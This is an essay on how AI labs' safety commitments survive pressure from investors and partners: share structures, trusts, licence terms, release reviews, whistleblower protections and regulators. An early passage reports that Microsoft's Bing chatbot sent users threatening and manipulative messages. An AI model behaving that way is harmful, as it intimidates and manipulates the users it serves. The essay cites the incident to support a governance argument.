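When two companies can each release a model, the less cautious one effectively decides how safe it must be before the public gets it. If the lab thinks the model needs six more months of testing but its partner thinks it is ready, the lab can delay only its own version. Likewise, a partner that refuses to release a risky model can't stop the lab from releasing it.

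Microsoft's Bing chatbot gives some support to this argument. In February 2023 it sent some users threatening and manipulative messages. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in its own products a month later after more work on the model's behaviour. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned its version separately. Whatever the cause, people could use a badly behaved version of GPT-4 before OpenAI thought its own was ready.

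A second company may, however, find dangers the first one missed. A cloud company sees how a wide range of customers use a model and usually has more experience than a lab in defending data centres. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 may be an example, though it came after Anthropic had released the model. OpenAI and Microsoft designed their Deployment Safety Board on the same principle.

Both arguments can be right, depending on what the second company is allowed to do. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each company has a 90% chance of noticing. If only the lab reviews the model, the chance of a mistaken release is 10%. If both companies must agree to a release, both have to miss the danger, and the chance falls to 1%. If either can release the model alone, one mistake is enough, and the chance rises to 19%.

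Now suppose the partner is careless and notices the danger only half the time. If both companies have to agree to a release, even this partner cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. If the partner can release the model alone, the risk rises to 55%.

These figures hold only if the companies make their mistakes independently. But the companies may use similar tests, share their results and both want to launch, in which case they will often miss the same dangers. A second review would then help less than calculated, and a second company with the power to release would do less harm. Even so, a partner that can only object to a release makes the model safer, or at worst does nothing, while a partner that can release it alone adds another way for an unsafe model to get out.

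Microsoft's unreviewed test in India showed that a partner may release a model alone even after agreeing to a joint review.

A less cautious release by a partner can also affect the lab's own standards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included saying so publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This makes some sense because holding a model back achieves less once people can get something equally dangerous elsewhere. But if a partner retrained OpenAI's weights and released the result with weaker safeguards, OpenAI might have a reason to loosen the limits on the original model.

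## Which governance structures and contract terms could make commitments last?

OpenAI answers partly to a charitable foundation and Anthropic partly to a trust, neither of which exists to make money. Both can replace company directors. OpenAI's old board had a similar power over its chief executive, but when it removed him in November 2023, it could not make the removal last. Neither the foundation nor the trust controls an investor that already holds a model, so a lab may also need different contracts or help from the law.

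### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put its purpose ahead of profit, but shareholders normally choose the directors. In 2023 Anthropic gave part of that choice to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect more of the directors over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They can now elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company.

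Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes of stock that came with the November 2026 listing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
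| F | The seven founders, through one company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders decide those seats. Amazon and Google cannot vote for any of the seven directors. Shares that either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer become Class A and gain votes. But all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote, so an activist who bought both stakes still could not outvote the founders.

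The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust would still elect a majority of the board, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms. A new group of shareholders would therefore need several years to replace even the directors it could vote on.

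This is strong protection against a takeover by investors. It is less clear how the trust would stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to refer a decision to release a dangerous model to the board.

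So the trustees would have to find out about the model, then persuade their four directors to oppose its launch or replace them with people who would. Those directors would have to instruct the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop the launch, and dismiss him if he refused. That could take weeks, but a launch can happen in a day.

The trust also needs to keep its seats filled. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break a tie. For more than four months, then, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, also notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so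 the trustees may not be able to fill all four alone.

### Who could overrule the trust?

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let shareholders convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. In the charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and guessed that the separate, secret trust agreement contained one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque on 22 October.

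Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, as an exhibit to its listing documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

If he is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat its trust much as OpenAI's defeated its board, although Anthropic's employees could vote instead of threatening to resign. Many of them joined because of the company's mission, so they might well side with the trustees in a dispute about safety. Still, the arrangement protects Anthropic's commitments from its investors much better than from its founders and staff.

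Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a rival loses the special voting stock. Losing it wouldn't stop many people from leaving, because the stock has no economic value. The share structure also doesn't stop Amazon or Google from offering jobs to Anthropic's whole staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's.

The trustees' independence depends on who they are. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. The present trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman;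 and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, although trustees who can judge whether managers are telling the truth may be more useful than an AI safety specialist who can't.

### What investors can still do by contract

Five financing agreements that Anthropic filed with its listing documents show that investors without votes can still reward fast growth. The agreements are with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't work out how long a delay could last before it put the money at risk.

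Zinner points out that such rights don't prove that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. But if the trustees' directors wanted to delay a model, management could truthfully tell them that the company might lose billions of dollars in funding.

The listing reduced this problem a little by turning $12.5 billion of conditional funding into money that Anthropic has whatever it does next. Google bought $10 billion of shares, which used up half of the $20 billion that Anthropic could still have requested from it subject to conditions. The chipmaker AMD paid $2.5 billion that it would otherwise have owed only as Anthropic installed its chips. Anthropic expects to keep a total of about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies, most of which supply it with chips or computing.

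### The pause that Anthropic removed from its policy

Neither the trust nor the investors' lack of votes preserved Anthropic's best-known safety commitment. From 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's key statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

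Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Some of the old requirements became recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

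Anthropic's main reason was that some of these promises make sense only if other companies match them, because less careful labs would overtake it if it stopped alone. An executive told TIME, in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company saw little sense in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The employee who led the revision had pushed for it for about a year, and defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and that people had too easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in a way it couldn't later undo.

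Critics reply that Anthropic's staff gave them that impression. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites one critic who says employees told him so more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. He also asks why another lab should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

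Anthropic reasonably argues that a pause by one lab might achieve little. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and its original promise didn't depend on what they did. A rule can't protect against competitive pressure if the company drops it when rivals move fast. Such policies can still have value, contrary to what some critics think, because the existing safeguards stayed in place and outside reviewers may find problems that a pause rule would have missed.

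None of these accounts describes an investor asking for the change. Anthropic's dependence on capital may still have contributed to it, because a lab that falls behind its rivals will struggle to earn enough to pay its cloud bills.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

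This was more than Anthropic had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Public shareholders did not clearly punish the company. Its shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), though share prices move for many reasons.

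The delay is still a weak test of whether commitments survive dependence on investors:

- Anthropic had just raised the money. It has $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months from the end of September, or about $8 billion for an average six weeks. It can cover that easily from the $117 billion.
- Nobody could have forced Anthropic to delay, and nobody can stop it from resuming early. Managers chose the delay after removing the rule that might have required one.
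- Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
- No investor is known to have objected, so the announcement tells us little about what Anthropic would do if one did.

A harder test would come if Anthropic were short of cash, a rival had just overtaken it, and a finished model failed a safety test a month before a revenue target was due.

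### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's protections came partly from outside the company. It needed to convert its for-profit arm in 2025, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could have challenged the conversion in court. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted conditions. The main ones for safety are:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.
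- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

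The third condition goes further than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance profit against purpose, as Anthropic's directors still must. The attorneys general can also object to changes, which makes these promises harder to give up in a negotiation than the AGI clause, where Microsoft was the only other party.

The conditions don't seem to have cost OpenAI any capital. It agreed to them in October 2025 and raised $122 billion within six months.

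Under the Preparedness Framework, staff assess a model and recommend safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but only if it learns of a problem in time, and OpenAI's previous directors found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants. But she thought that for directors on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. The foundation held about 26%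 of the company after the conversion, so it also gains financially from a successful launch.

The conditions bind OpenAI but not its partners. If the committee halts a model, OpenAI must withhold it. Microsoft, however, has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032 and made no promise to the attorneys general, so whether it must also withhold the model depends only on the terms of that license.

### A license that depends on a safety review

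Suppose OpenAI's license had let Microsoft show a model to the public only after their joint Deployment Safety Board had approved it in writing. The 2022 test of GPT-4 in India would then have been an unlicensed use of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could have asked a court to stop the test, or suspended Microsoft's access to the next model.

OpenAI probably wouldn't have done either, because it wanted Microsoft's next investment. The condition would have worked better if someone who didn't need the money could have enforced it. US contract law generally lets two companies give a third party the right to enforce a term and agree not to change that term without the third party's consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or an independent trustee could fill this role today.

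An investor would pay somewhat less for such a license. If Brant, the investor in the earlier example, expects to earn $1 billion a year from Alder's models and expects reviews to delay them for five weeks a year, it would lose nearly $100 million a year. It might therefore reduce its offer by about a tenth. A lab with several bidders can afford that, but a lab about to run out of cash would find it much harder.

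The reviewers may be too lenient, because both companies would appoint them and both usually want the launch. A partner that competes with the lab could also misuse the review to delay the lab's products. The contract could reduce that risk by letting the reviewers restrict only the partner's releases.

### Keeping the keys to the weights

A lab could make it technically difficult for a partner to release a model without approval, instead of suing afterwards. It would store the weights encrypted on the partner's servers. Each time the partner started the model, the chips would send the lab a signed report of the software they were running. If the lab approved, it would send back a decryption key that worked only inside a protected part of the chip. The lab could refuse a key for a product that nobody had reviewed, or stop renewing a key it had already issued.

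In India, this would have made more difference than a contract term, because someone at OpenAI would have had to approve the test, and the directors could later have found out who did.

The lab would be the enforcer, so it would face the same commercial pressure, and an investor about to commit a large sum could ask for the key. Anthropic already has a rule that could help. loops reports that, under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify its trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the rule required the trust's consent instead, managers could not hand over the weights during a negotiation without persuading trustees who had no shares.

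Keeping the power to switch off its model would probably be the most expensive remedy for a lab that needs capital. Investors want to be able to keep serving customers if the lab collapses, as Microsoft wanted to in November 2023, and few would invest $10 billion in a model that the lab could switch off. A neutral party could ease some of their fear by holding a spare key and releasing it if the lab went bankrupt.

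There are two serious objections. First, Amazon and Google design many of the chips Anthropic uses, so the lab would be relying on an investor's hardware to keep that investor out. Second, a remote switch could weaken a lab's legal position. Anthropic won its California case against the Pentagon partly because the government couldn't explain how Anthropic might disable a model already in use. A lab with a remote switch would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't do this. Military versions might have to omit the keys, although those may be the versions where the lab most wants its limits to hold.

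### Promises that bind the next owner

DeepMind's founders could have made an outside charity a party to Google's promise about military use and given it the right to sue. When Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025, or signed its classified contract in 2026, the charity could have gone to court without risking anybody's job.

One precedent outside AI is Unilever's purchase of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when Unilever agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reports that seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told the magazine that the independent directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, "and they couldn’t easily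 be removed."

His objection is a good one, because an owner has to live with decisions by people who don't bear the consequences and may be wrong. A board that fixed DeepMind's rules in 2014 might have blocked work that most people would now support, such as defending hospitals from cyberattacks. An owner can also get around such restrictions, as Unilever did in 2022 when it sold its Israeli ice cream business to a local company and sales continued. A technology company could similarly license a model to a subsidiary that had never agreed to the restrictions, unless they covered everyone who received the model.

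An outside enforcer would have lowered the founders' sale price, because Google would presumably have offered less for a lab whose work a charity could keep out of a whole market. But founders with two bidders, as DeepMind's apparently had, will never be in a better position to ask for such a term.

In a license-and-hire deal, no new owner inherits the startup's safety rules, so the startup would have to put them in the license. This would have changed little at Inflection, which had no published safety framework, and so no thresholds to pass on, when Microsoft licensed its models. Inflection could have required Microsoft to write a framework before using the models, but Microsoft did so by March 2025 anyway, so the requirement would only have made it happen sooner. A license condition could have helped more at Character.AI. If the rule against open-ended chats with under-18s had been a condition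 attached to its technology, a buyer in the bankruptcy would know that it needed permission to drop the rule. Even then, a bankruptcy court might let the buyer take the assets without the condition, so a regulator would enforce the rule more reliably than a contract would.

### Narrower vetoes for investors

Microsoft's right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure gave it leverage over the AGI clause in 2025. The 2019 contract could have barred Microsoft from withholding approval as a way to change a safety term. It could also have waived Microsoft's veto over mergers if OpenAI joined another lab under its Charter, which would have preserved the merge-and-assist promise.

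OpenAI would have had to enforce the first limit itself, and it would have struggled to prove a breach. The October 2025 deal covered shares, cloud purchases and licenses together, so Microsoft could say that it had bargained over the price. The merger exception is easier for a court to apply, because the court only has to decide whether the veto covers a merger.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a sought-after lab gives up very little by limiting investors' formal powers. Amazon and Google together invested about $51 billion in non-voting shares. The listing documents warned public buyers that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and the offering still raised a record sum. Investors have also grown used to such limits. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

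OpenAI in 2019 was in a much weaker position. Microsoft supplied 85% of the partnership's money and could reasonably ask for some control over how it was used. A veto can also protect outsiders when founders behave badly, and a lab with a wide safety exception could call almost any decision a safety decision. A more basic limitation is that investors have other sources of leverage. An investor that gives up its veto can still make its next payment conditional on a revenue target, as Google did.

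### Protecting people who report a broken promise

OpenAI's directors learned of the India test only by chance. A protected way to report it might have alerted them while the test was still running.

California's SB 53 now provides some whistleblower protection. Frontier developers may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and share what they learn with their directors. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover their legal costs.

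Letting safety staff speak out costs a lab almost no capital, since an investor's return doesn't depend on silencing them. An investor may even benefit, because it also wants to know if managers are hiding a serious problem.

The California law would not have covered every case. The India test probably didn't pose a catastrophic danger, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. An employee who reported the superalignment team's missing computing power would have had an even weaker claim, because it was not illegal for OpenAI to break its public 20% pledge. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so an employee could safely report the breach of a computing pledge that appeared in one, but a lab can avoid this by leaving the pledge out.

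Labs also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. An employee who gives a journalist details of a model's weaknesses may help a criminal exploit them. The California protection doesn't cover disclosures to the press, and it might not help the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, because that dispute is partly about which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. A clearer rule would name a few outside bodies that staff may always consult, such as the government's testing institutes.

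### When a regulator treats a broken promise as deception

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

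To win a deception case, the FTC has to show that a company said something likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that the statement mattered to their choices. The promise about patient data in DeepMind's Streams app would have been a fairly good candidate in the United States, because people care who sees their medical records. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research is a poor candidate, since few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of it.

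Anthropic's pause commitment falls somewhere between the two. Some customers chose Claude because of the company's reputation for safety, but changing a policy and announcing the change isn't deceptive in itself. The FTC would need evidence that Anthropic never meant to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it. The employee who led the revision had been pushing for it for about a year, so lawyers might ask what the company told customers during that time, but this wouldn't show that the company had already decided to make the change.

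Listing on a stock exchange lets Anthropic's shareholders sue if the prospectus misled them about something important, and the securities regulator can bring its own case. Damages from shareholder suits would go to investors, and only if the share price fell, so this helps the public mainly by making executives more careful about what they say.

An FTC case would raise a lab's cost of capital only indirectly, because investors would want a discount for the risk of a long investigation. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can get an order and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. The order would at least let the government enforce a promise that had been voluntary.

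Politics makes it awkward to rely on the FTC to enforce safety commitments. The agency is part of the same government that tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work for keeping two of its limits, so a lab might reasonably fear that investigators will choose their targets for political reasons. State attorneys general can bring similar cases, which spreads the power among officials of both parties.

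Enforcement could also make labs promise less. If a company risks an investigation whenever it revises a specific commitment, its lawyers will advise it to publish vague ones. This may already be happening. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's listing documents played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. New York and California partly avoid the problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so a lab can't respond by publishing nothing. But both states let labs set their own thresholds, and a lab worried about enforcement can choose ones it never expects to reach.
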